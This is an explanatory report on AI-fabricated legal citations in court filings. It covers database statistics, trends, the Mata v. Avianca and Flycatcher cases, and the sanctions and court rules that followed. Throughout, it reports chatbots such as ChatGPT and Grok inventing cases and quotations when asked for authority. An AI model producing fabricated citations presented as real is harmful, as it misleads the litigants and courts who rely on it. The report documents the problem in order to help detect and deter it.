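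A plaintiff who finds the case still has to work out whether it supports the point. Lawyers are trained to separate a court's ruling from its summary of one side's argument, but a newcomer may see a promising sentence and stop there. A complaint rarely needs case law, so the simplest solution is often to delete the citation, but that won't work for a brief opposing a motion to dismiss.

The early steps are much easier in Canada. CanLII, a free nonprofit database maintained by the Federation of Law Societies of Canada, covers every Canadian jurisdiction and is generally complete for decisions since 2001. In *O.K. v Southern Ontario Secondary Schools Association* (2025), the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario could therefore describe checking that a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII". An American court can't reasonably assume that everyone has such an easy way to check.

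Better database coverage would also make a "not found" result stronger evidence of fabrication. If a US database lacked only 1% of genuine citations instead of 10.2%, 88% of the simple checker's alarms would be correct when 6.57% of citations are fabricated, and 55% would be correct when 1.23% are. Liu and colleagues recommend that US courts provide free access to official versions of their opinions, which would supply missing page numbers as well as missing cases.

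CanLII didn't allow automated agents to search its database as of May 2026, so Canadians can't yet have a program like the ones in LePhantomCite do all the checking. They have to look up and read each case themselves.

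## What the recorded cases show

A false citation usually enters the public record only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it. The largest list of such decisions is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a free online database. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started it in April 2025 because he found little data on how often AI-invented material reached the courts. It held 116 cases in May 2025 and 2,334 in November 2026.

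### How a case enters the database

Charlotin lists court decisions, not filings. A decision qualifies only if the judge discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on material an AI made up. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. Most entries concern false citations, but invented exhibits and arguments count too.

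According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the researcher finds decisions for the database through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Each entry gives the court, the date, the kind of party, the kind of error and the outcome. There is also a field for the AI tool, but the tool is often unknown. Vaquill, a legal data company, analyzed the database's downloadable file in October 2026 and found that 466 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers had "Implied" or "Unidentified" in that field.

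The next table shows how fast the list has grown. The first total comes from Willison's (2025) post, also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, the second from Cronkite News (2025), the third from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the last two from Vaquill and Robert. Some dates are the articles' publication dates, so the daily averages are approximate.

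| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | |
| October 28, 2025 | 486 | 2.4 |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 3.6 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

### Countries, parties and kinds of error

In October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases (68%) came from the United States and the rest from dozens of other countries. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there, so the US share doesn't mean Americans cite more false cases than anyone else. According to UNC Law Library, about 720 of the 1,058 US cases listed at the start of June came from federal courts and about 340 from state courts.

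Most of the US cases involve people without lawyers:

| US cases | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented | 189 (58%) | 885 (59%) |
| Lawyers | 128 (40%) | 587 (39%) |
| All | 324 | 1,492 |

The worldwide split is similar. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025, updated 2026) counts 803 self-represented litigants, 509 lawyers and 16 judges among 1,345 incidents as of April 2026. Liu and colleagues write that the self-represented share has risen steadily every year, but in the US it rose by only about one percentage point in these twelve months.

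Self-represented people are heavily overrepresented in the recorded cases relative to their share of federal civil cases, which was about 17% in fiscal 2025. They may make more of these errors, but they may also get caught more often, because their opponents usually have lawyers with access to Westlaw or Lexis. In *Cojom v. Roblen* (2025), a federal case in Connecticut, a lawyer cited three fabricated cases against a self-represented opponent. The judge had to investigate them because "there was not an adversary capable" of pointing them out, according to the order as quoted in Charlotin's entry.

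Fabrication is the most common kind of error. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* reports fabricated cases or citations in 91% of 342 database entries. More than half of the entries with fabrications also had other errors, such as false quotations. In a run of 50 entries dated November 4 to 17, 2025, Charlotin recorded fabrications in 39 (78%) and only misquotations or misstatements in the other 11.

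### Is the number falling?

Liu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that filings with fabricated citations were growing steadily and that the problem was "not yet self-correcting". In October, *Commit or Abstain?* reported that the number of cases was still growing, noting that 1,264 of the 2,203 then listed were from 2026. Charlotin, however, sees a decline. His counts for 2026, as given by Robert, are 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of November 23. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

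These claims conflict less than they seem to. Subtracting the four quarterly counts from 2,334 leaves 944 cases for all the years before 2026, so 2026 already has by far the most cases of any year, even though the quarterly count fell during it. Liu and colleagues' chart also shows a cumulative total, which can't go down. They published in June, when the only drop in today's figures, from 462 to 435, was still in progress.

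The decline is uncertain because Charlotin often finds decisions months after judges issue them. He had listed 712 cases by December 29, 2025, but his database now has 944 from before 2026, so about a quarter of those were added later. If the third-quarter count grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500 and exceed the first quarter's current count. It will probably grow less, since Charlotin has already had almost eight weeks to find those cases. The counts for earlier quarters may also grow.

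The number of cases Charlotin adds to his database each day fell from 5.0 between May and October to 3.4 in the following six weeks. This supports a real decline, because late discoveries don't make the latest period look artificially low when cases are counted by the date they were added. But six weeks is a short period, and the rate also depends on how hard he looks for cases. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

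Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Liu and colleagues found a higher fabrication rate for GPT-5.1, which points the other way, but that model predates the 2026 models. Decisions also lag behind the filings they discuss. In *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac*, a federal case in Indiana, the lawyer filed the briefs before a magistrate judge recommended a penalty, and the final order came three months after that recommendation, in May 2025. Many of the decisions from the third quarter of 2026 must therefore concern documents written with older models. If the newest models are much better, most of the benefit hasn't shown up in the decisions yet.

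Judges may also have stopped writing about every false citation. Charlotin lists no outcome, not even a warning, for 21 of the 50 entries from November 2025. If a judge ignores a false citation or mentions it only in passing, there is no entry. More judges may do this as the problem becomes familiar, which would lower the count even if filings didn't change. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

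The errors may be changing as well. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The drop from 91% to 78% in the share of entries with fabrications fits that observation, but the second figure comes from only 50 entries, and Burton may have sorted the errors differently. If a chatbot with a search tool replaces an invented case with a real one that doesn't support the point, a database lookup no longer exposes the error. The count would then fall faster than the number of false citations. The downloadable file lists the date and the kind of error, so a researcher could check whether entries without fabrications have become more common.

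The number of decisions probably fell during 2026, but the data don't show by how much, or whether false citations in filings also fell.

Charlotin also thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* makes a similar point by comparing 955 US cases with the roughly 40 million begun in US courts since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio, a legal software company, cautions that the count includes only errors that someone caught. The 40 million figure is also too broad to be informative, because many of those cases never involved a contested legal argument, let alone one that AI wrote.

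Limiting the comparison to federal civil cases with a self-represented party gives a higher figure. Shah and Levy's annual counts add up to about 100,000 such cases in fiscal 2023 to 2025. Even if all 885 US entries for self-represented people came from those cases, the recorded rate would be below 1%. This supports Charlotin's view, but only for detected errors.

### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analyzed the 114 US cases involving lawyers or paralegals that Charlotin had listed by October 2025. She read the orders, identified the firms responsible and looked up their size. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000.

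The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy or probate that don't fit those labels. An AI tool was named in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Products that Westlaw and Lexis sell to lawyers also appeared, so paying for a legal tool didn't prevent the problem.

Pfefferkorn describes the typical offender as a small plaintiff's practice using ChatGPT. Her description covers only those who got caught, so it doesn't establish that small firms have a higher error rate. She notes that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. But lawyers in these practices have fewer colleagues to check a brief before filing, which makes a higher rate plausible. To settle the question, a researcher would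 need to know how many briefs firms of each size file.

The number of lawyers caught has since grown. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Contract disputes were the most common subject, with 135 entries, followed by torts (76), civil rights (68) and employment (61).

### The United Kingdom

Matthew Lee, a barrister in England and Wales, keeps a separate list for the UK. It grew from 76 entries on September 3, 2026 (Lee 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on October 28 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Unlike Charlotin's, his list includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. The increase also reflects when Lee added the cases, so it doesn't show that UK courts issued more such decisions while the American count fell.

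He provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving people or companies without lawyers, 18% as involving lawyers, and 18% as mixed or unclear. The First-tier and Upper Tribunals, which hear disputes such as immigration and tax appeals, account for 37% of the entries, Employment Tribunals for 24%, and the High Court for 17%.

*AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor in the UK had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search.

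### Complaints and briefs

The database has no field for the type of filing, so nobody can filter it for complaints. Searching for the word "complaint" doesn't work either, because it often describes what the court dismissed. In *Grimmer v. Citibank* (2025), for example, the outcome is "Complaint dismissed with prejudice", but the four fabricated cases were in the plaintiff's brief opposing dismissal.

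Charlotin's longer summaries often give enough detail to tell what kind of document was involved, as they do for about 15 of a run of 23 entries dated May 12 to 25, 2025. Two of those documents opened a case, one in Brazil and one in Israel. None of the nine US documents was a complaint. They were mostly motions and briefs, along with an objection, a petition for an appeal and material from an expert witness.

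Other US entries fit the same pattern. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely publicized case, the lawyers cited invented decisions in a brief opposing a motion to dismiss. In *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton* (2024), Charlotin records a fabricated case in a motion to send the lawsuit back to state court. In *HoosierVac*, according to Charlotin's summary, the lawyer cited three fabricated cases, each in a separate brief.

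Nine documents are too few to estimate a rate. If a quarter of all recorded US false citations were in complaints, a sample of nine would still contain none about 8% of the time. The entries do suggest that complaints are a small minority of the recorded cases. A better estimate would require checking the type of filing in a few hundred of the US decisions.

### Two cases that began with false citations

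In the Brazilian case, *Andrade v. Tribunal Superior do Trabalho* (2025), a lawyer filed a complaint with the Supreme Federal Court alleging that a ruling had violated that court's precedents. The judge found that some of the cited decisions were irrelevant or misrepresented and that others were invented. The complaint also misdescribed one of the court's binding statements of law, which concerned pay for military service.

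The complaint's pages carried the label "Criado com MobiOffice" ("Created with MobiOffice"). The court checked and found that this office software has a built-in AI writing assistant. It concluded from the label and the false citations that the lawyer had probably used AI and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge rejected the complaint, ordered the claimant to pay double the court costs and referred the lawyer to the bar.

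In the Israeli case, *Ehrlich v. Israel National Academy of Sciences* (2025), a man without a lawyer asked a court to order the academy to let him speak at a conference on the uses and dangers of AI in research. He disclosed that he had used AI to prepare the request and asked the court to treat any "technical" error as a good-faith mistake. The judge found that many of the judgments cited in the request did not exist and refused to excuse them as technical errors, calling precedents "the beating heart of the pleadings". The court dismissed the request on its merits, with the false citations as a further reason, and fined him 500 shekels.

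Both documents differed somewhat from an American complaint. The Brazilian lawyer had to cite precedents because the claim was that a court had violated them, and the Israeli judge expected legal authority in the request. Both courts had a reason to look up the citations, which an American judge reading a complaint often lacks.

### Why false citations in complaints may go unnoticed

A motion to dismiss usually depends on the facts alleged in the complaint, so an American judge can decide it without reading any of the cases the plaintiff cited. The defendant's lawyer also has little need to check those cases, since the motion will usually argue that facts are missing or rely on the defendant's own authorities.

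In Cohen-Sasson's data, nearly half of the finished cases with AI-flagged non-form complaints ended before the defendant answered. A plaintiff may also file an amended complaint without the false citations, which gives the judge less reason to mention them.

A false citation is much more likely to be noticed in a brief than in a complaint. In *Newbern v. Desoto County School District* (2025), a self-represented plaintiff in Mississippi sued a police officer, who claimed qualified immunity. This defense protects officials unless they violated clearly established law, so the plaintiff needed earlier cases with similar facts. The court became suspicious because the cases she cited in her brief looked unusually relevant compared with her other authorities, and it found that several didn't exist. It dismissed the federal claims against the officer, partly as a penalty. The court might not have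 noticed the same citations in her complaint.

A rough calculation suggests how many complaints could contain unnoticed fabrications. Cohen-Sasson's quarterly average implies about 70,000 self-represented federal cases between ChatGPT's release and September 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. If AI wrote 9.8% of the complaints, his net share, it wrote about 6,900. If each of those cited three cases, about 250 would contain at least one fabrication at the fabrication rate of the best GPT-4o version, and nearly 1,300 at GPT-5.1's rate.

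These figures are not estimates of the true number, because the 9.8% comes from only two categories of lawsuit, the three citations are an assumption, and the fabrication rates come from prompts for other kinds of document. But even the lower figure would be hard to reconcile with how rarely complaints seem to appear in the database, unless most such fabrications go unrecorded. Running a citation checker on a random sample of complaints would give a direct estimate.

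### Human error

People got citations wrong long before chatbots, and occasionally invented them. Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 order from the federal court in Puerto Rico that discusses a made-up citation, but they describe such fabrications as rare. People more often distorted real cases. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, calls lawyers' misdescription of case law "nothing new".

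Courts also make citation errors. Courtready.ca, a Canadian legal research company, checked nearly 2,500 decisions that Canada's Federal Court published between January 2025 and August 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). Software compared the name of each cited case with its neutral citation, the code a court assigns to a ruling, and staff then read the decisions involved. They found 38 mismatches in 38 decisions, or about 1.5% of the decisions checked. If each decision cited ten cases, about 0.15% of citations would be mismatched, roughly an eighth of the rate for the best GPT-4o version.

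The audit didn't establish whether AI played a part in the mistakes. Tom Macintosh Zheng, the company's co-founder, treats the mistakes as innocent, and told the court about them partly because readers might wrongly blame AI. The court's policy is not to use AI in making judgments without first consulting the public. That policy doesn't prove that no judge used AI, and a judge could also have copied a wrong citation from a party's AI-written brief. Running the same audit on decisions from before 2022 would remove that doubt.

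The pre-ChatGPT briefs that Liu and colleagues studied contain human errors such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and "624 F.3d" for 642 F.3d. Readers can usually still recognize the real case despite such errors, whereas an AI fabrication often doesn't correspond to any real case.

The kind of error in a citation doesn't reliably show whether AI or a person made it. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual* (2025), an insurer blamed typing errors and impaired vision for the false citations in its motion. A federal judge in Missouri rejected that explanation because entire names, dates and courts were wrong, but later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors without AI. Charlotin's database still lists the case, with AI use marked as "Implied".

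## Sanctions and court rules

Federal court rules require anyone who files a document to check it first. A judge can penalize someone who files a false citation without checking it, whether a chatbot or a person made it up. Penalties have ranged from a warning to losing the case.

### The legal powers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a complaint, motion or other paper certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. This applies to people without lawyers as well as to lawyers, and the certification must follow "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Citing an invented case violates the rule because, as federal judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca*, "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". A wrong pincite usually wouldn't, since under the rule's official notes judges should not punish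 minor violations.

An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must send the motion to the filer and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the filer withdraws or corrects the challenged document in that time, the opponent can't file the motion. A judge can also issue an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why they shouldn't be sanctioned. There is no 21-day grace period in that case, but in New York's federal courts the judge must find subjective bad faith, which means more than carelessness, while unreasonable conduct is enough on an opponent's motion.

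These conditions may be another reason penalties over complaints seem rare. A plaintiff can delete an invented case within the 21 days and lose nothing, because the complaint didn't need case law.

Courts have several other powers:

| Power | Who it covers | What the court must find | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Lawyers, law firms and parties | A filing without a reasonable check | A fine, training, striking the document, or fees on an opponent's motion |
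| Inherent power | Lawyers and parties | Bad faith | Any suitable penalty, up to ending the case |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Lawyers | Unreasonable and vexatious conduct that multiplies the proceedings | The extra costs and fees it caused |
| Appellate Rule 46(c) | Lawyers in federal appeals courts | Conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, or a broken court rule | Discipline by that court |
| Bar discipline | Lawyers | A breach of professional conduct rules | Public censure, or in serious cases loss of the license |

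Section 1927 has little bearing on complaints. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (January 2026), a lawyer had sued over an alleged identity theft that the defendants' evidence contradicted. The trial judge ordered the lawyer and his firm to pay about $13,000 under § 1927, but the Fifth Circuit threw out the award because filing a complaint starts the proceedings rather than multiplying them.

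The Fifth Circuit also overturned an award of about $20,000 in Rule 11 fees because the trial judge had asked only whether the allegations were false, without giving the lawyer a proper chance to explain how he had investigated them. A judge who discovers a false citation must give the same kind of notice and hearing before imposing a penalty.

Judges disagree about whether Rule 11 covers what a person does after filing. Castel held that it does, because a 1993 amendment extended the certification to "later advocating" a document. The Fifth Circuit still follows its own 1988 decision, which applies the rule only to conduct up to the moment of signing. Under that approach, a judge would probably need a power other than Rule 11 to punish someone for refusing to correct a false citation.

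Lawyers sanctioned in one court can face consequences in others. After a federal court in Texas admonished a lawyer over a brief with false citations, a New York appeals court publicly censured him for the same conduct, according to NYSBA. In May 2026, a Massachusetts judge refused to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case there. Calvert reports that the judge relied on a 2025 sanction in Wyoming over eight invented cases and found no sign that the lawyer had learned from it.

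### How *Mata v. Avianca* led to a penalty

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT to research the brief. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it.

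Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it gave him an argument with no case law. It produced the invented cases only after he typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases". This is one lawyer's experience with a 2023 model, but it fits Naboulsi's later finding that asking for citations makes trained models produce more false ones.

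| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | LoDuca files the brief without reading any of the cases |
| March 15 | Avianca's lawyers tell the court that they can't find most of them |
| April 11–12 | Castel, who can't find several either, orders LoDuca to produce nine decisions |
| April 25 | LoDuca files copies or excerpts of eight, including six that ChatGPT invented |
| May 4 | Castel orders LoDuca to show cause |
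| May 25 | The lawyers admit for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT |
| May 26 | Castel extends the order to Schwartz and the firm |
| June 8 | Both lawyers testify under oath |
| June 22 | Castel announces the penalty |

Anyone who read the documents filed on April 25 should have noticed that something was wrong. One supposed decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a lawsuit over a man's death and then became a different man's complaint about missing a flight. The clerk of the appeals court named in the document confirmed that the decision wasn't real.

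The lawyers' explanations made matters worse. LoDuca had obtained extra time by telling the court he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Schwartz wrote that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded at the hearing that ChatGPT had been the source of his research. He had also searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but did not disclose this.

Castel found bad faith partly through "conscious avoidance", which means deliberately not confirming something you know is very likely true. He wrote that sloppy research alone would merely have been unreasonable. But Schwartz had strong signs that the cases didn't exist, and LoDuca had signed without inquiring.

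The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a joint $5,000 penalty. They also had to send the ruling to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel took into account their remorse, their clean records, the bad publicity and the training their firm had arranged. He awarded no legal fees because Avianca hadn't asked for any.

In Mata v. Avianca, Judge Castel suggested that an early admission would have changed the outcome. The lawyers admitted the problem ten weeks after Avianca's warning, and much of the conduct he described as bad faith happened in that period.

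### Honesty after getting caught

While appealing earlier sanctions against her firm, Heather Hersh filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. In a second *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* ruling, from February 2026, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod describes how Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The court checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. Hersh then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

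The court didn't believe her, concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief, and fined her $2,500. According to Legal Newsline, she might have avoided the sanction by admitting the truth. Her side had won the appeal about six weeks before the fine, when the court threw out the sanctions against her firm.

Fines don't closely track the number of errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The fine was four times Hersh's, for a similar number of false statements. In a New York foreclosure appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* (2026), a lawyer paid $5,000 for filings with 23 invented citations, many of which he submitted after learning of the problem. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate, but NYSBA reports that this didn't help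 him.

A lawyer who admits a mistake may still face an inquiry. In *Disruptive Resources v. Ballistic Barrier Products*, a Delaware patent case, a lawyer told the court about errors that AI had introduced into a joint brief, and Judge Choe-Groves still ordered him to show cause. Such orders may discourage some lawyers from coming forward, but a judge has to know how the errors happened before deciding whether to overlook them.

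Appeals courts also disagree about how severe sanctions should be. The Third Circuit went no further than reprimanding a lawyer for misleading summaries and wrong citations because it had never warned lawyers about unverified AI research, but a dissenting judge thought no warning was necessary. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an entire appeal over false citations, although some of its judges thought dismissal was too harsh. In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit told a lawyer to take more care. Judge Hamilton dissented, pointing to "an astonishing number" of erroneous and invented citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

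In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers for fake citations and misrepresentations in appeal briefs. Hicks cites that decision as an example of appeals courts quoting Castel's line about fake opinions. A month later, in *United States v. Farris*, the same court listed six steps lawyers should take when they use AI. Published advice like this makes it harder for lawyers to argue that they had no warning.

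### Repeated false citations

The harshest penalties have gone to people who continued after a warning. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief in June 2025 that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, found the errors and gave Feldman a chance to tell the court himself. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft.

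In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla then ordered Feldman to show cause. His response compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal, and attributed to *Mata* a quotation that came from a law firm's online article about the case. While waiting for his hearing, he submitted a third document that cited another nonexistent decision.

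Courts in New York weigh five factors before imposing a penalty that ends a case:

- whether the misconduct was in bad faith
- how much it harmed the other side
- whether it was part of a pattern
- whether and when the person corrected it
- whether it is likely to happen again

Failla found that all five counted against Feldman. In February 2026, she struck Affable's motion and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits. In October, she ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the errors, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. She noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

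The default judgment is open to criticism because it punishes Affable for its lawyer's conduct. The Supreme Court has long held that a party is bound by the acts of the lawyer it chose, so the judgment has a firm legal basis. But nothing in Failla's findings suggests that Affable knew about the false citations. She wrote that she had considered lesser penalties, but she did not discuss particular ones, such as removing Feldman from the case.

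In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified a junior lawyer and two supervisors. The junior lawyer had used the chatbot Grok to draft at least ten filings with false citations, although she had attended a course on AI ethics. The judge also made the three lawyers send the ruling to every judge in their pending cases. These sanctions penalized the lawyers rather than their client, although the client had to find new lawyers.

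### Supervisors and local counsel

Judges increasingly hold senior lawyers responsible for their juniors' citations. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect* (2026), a New York trial judge fined a newly qualified lawyer and her supervisor $1,000 each and ordered their firm to pay $8,000 toward the other side's costs. NYSBA reports that the supervisor said he didn't know how to use AI. The judge treated this as a failure of competence, because the supervisor needed to understand the risk of using AI to be able to supervise her work.

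Responsibility is harder to assign when an out-of-state lawyer writes a brief and a local lawyer helps file it. Federal courts often require an outside lawyer to work with local counsel, a lawyer already admitted to practice in that court. Judge Mark Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.com Inc*, writes that local lawyers in Philadelphia swear to ensure that their out-of-town colleagues follow the rules. The out-of-town lawyer in that case had to pay $4,000 for eight fake citations, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). Local counsel didn't have to pay, but both lawyers had to send the ruling to interested parties.

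In November 2026, a magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief that cited AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

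Local counsel fared much worse in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The judge ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay $95,000 of the defendants' legal fees and assigned 15% of that, or $14,250, to local counsel. The out-of-state lawyer owed the other $80,750, plus a $15,500 sanction.

The Delaware result rewards honesty, but receiving a brief late is a weak excuse for not checking its citations. Looking up 20 citations takes an hour or two, and local counsel can refuse to file a document that nobody has checked.

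### What false citations cost the other side

The largest monetary sanctions are usually legal fees rather than fines. A Rule 11 fine should be no larger than necessary to deter similar conduct, while a fee award depends on how much time the opponent spent dealing with the false citations. Rule 11 allows a judge to award those fees only if the opponent filed a motion. Otherwise, the judge needs another source of authority, such as § 1927 or the court's inherent power.

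In a Texas bankruptcy case from July 2026, a lawyer had filed motions with invented authorities, and the other side spent 44.6 hours on the matter. The judge ordered the lawyer and his clients to pay $29,877, or about $670 an hour, and told the lawyer to take six hours of training on AI in court. In a California copyright and contract case, a judge ordered $25,000 in fees for responding to an error-filled motion and for the dispute that followed (Sawicki, 2026, *Calif. Atty Wins $25K Fee Sanction Over AI Errors*).

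In *Noland*, the court refused to award fees to the other side because its lawyers hadn't noticed the fabricated quotations. The *Billups* judge also criticized the opposing lawyers for failing to alert the court. These rulings give lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations, which helps the court but adds to the cost of every case.

In a California class action, a magistrate judge fined the plaintiffs' lawyer only $250, but also struck his motions to approve a settlement, referred him for discipline, and found him inadequate to represent the class, according to Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026). Class members will therefore wait longer for any money.

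### Penalties for people without lawyers

Most self-represented people caught with false citations have received no fine. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that at least 24 in the United States had received monetary sanctions by March 2026, according to Charlotin's database. The database had already listed 189 US cases involving self-represented people by October 2025, so the share was at most about one in eight. But more than half of the 24 sanctions dated from December 2025 or later, which suggests judges were becoming less patient.

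New York's state courts were especially lenient. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases over a year in which judges responded to false material with sanctions or warnings. Six involved people without lawyers, none of whom received a large fine. In *Julien v. Arthur*, a child custody case, a New York appeals court has since ruled that filing an unchecked AI-written brief with false information warrants a sanction even if the filer has no lawyer.

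Other courts have issued warnings with conditions. In the Delaware Court of Chancery, Senior Magistrate Selena Molina declined to sanction a self-represented plaintiff whose use of AI had raised concerns, partly because nobody had clearly shown that his filings contained false material. She ordered him to certify any future AI use and warned that "this leniency will not continue" if he failed to comply, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI.

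As of March 2026, the largest award against a self-represented person in Charlotin's database was more than $66,000. The plaintiff had sued in federal court in California, claiming rights to website names such as "a.com". He apologized for false citations and then filed more, along with duplicate motions. The judge granted less than a third of the over $210,000 that the defendant's lawyers requested. The award also covered other bad-faith conduct, and Strom quotes Charlotin as saying that false citations are often "only one factor amongst many" in such penalties.

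Courts have also ordered self-represented people to pay when their conduct was less extreme. In August 2026, a California appeals court ordered a married couple who had relied on nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotations to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal, and left the amount to the trial court, according to California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). The same month, the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife $1,000 for citing four nonexistent decisions. He filed them after learning from a lawyer that they were fake, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026).

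### Arguments for and against leniency

The best argument for leniency is that many people without lawyers don't know that chatbots invent cases, and can't easily check whether a case is real. Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", which can include having no legal training and no Westlaw subscription. In New York's federal courts, honest ignorance may also defeat a sanction that the judge initiates, because it isn't bad faith.

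Fines also burden individuals more than law firms. A $2,500 fine like Hersh's is more than six times the $405 fee for filing a federal lawsuit. The risk of owing that much for an honest mistake could keep people with good claims out of court, including those who couldn't find a lawyer to take their case.

On the other hand, an invented case takes just as long to investigate no matter who cites it. Kristin White, a Denver lawyer who defends employers, told Strom that suits by people without lawyers cost about 10% to 15% more to defend than typical employment claims. She blamed larger settlement demands, extra motions and longer fights over evidence, so false citations can account for only part of the extra cost. And some defendants are individuals with little money, like the ex-wife in Quebec.

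A court has fewer ways to influence someone who isn't a lawyer, because there is no license to suspend and no firm to supervise the work. If warnings never lead to a harsher penalty, a person who doesn't mind them can keep filing. A plaintiff who doesn't trust a citation in a complaint can leave it out.

Warning people first and penalizing them if they do it again answers most of these concerns. Someone who has been warned can no longer claim ignorance, and an honest person loses nothing by being warned. A judge can skip the warning when someone clearly knew the cases were false, as the man in Quebec did. However, a judge in another court may not know about the earlier warning, although an opponent could find it by searching for the person's previous cases.

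### Rules meant to prevent false citations

Some courts have tried to prevent false citations with new rules. A court can require filers to disclose that they used AI, to certify that a person checked its output, or to verify every authority whether or not they used AI.

The Fifth Circuit proposed a rule that would have required lawyers and self-represented people to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text. The court received 13 comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accurate filings. It dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website.

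*Fletcher* doesn't settle whether that was the right choice. A lawyer who gives evasive answers to direct questions might also sign a false certificate. But the certificate would have raised the issue with Hersh before she filed, and a false statement on it would have made bad faith easier to prove.

Disclosure rules can also be hard to follow because many word processors, search engines and legal databases now include AI, so people may not realize they have used it. The rules can burden someone who only had a chatbot correct the grammar. Judges may then receive so many disclosures that these do little to help them identify which filings need checking.

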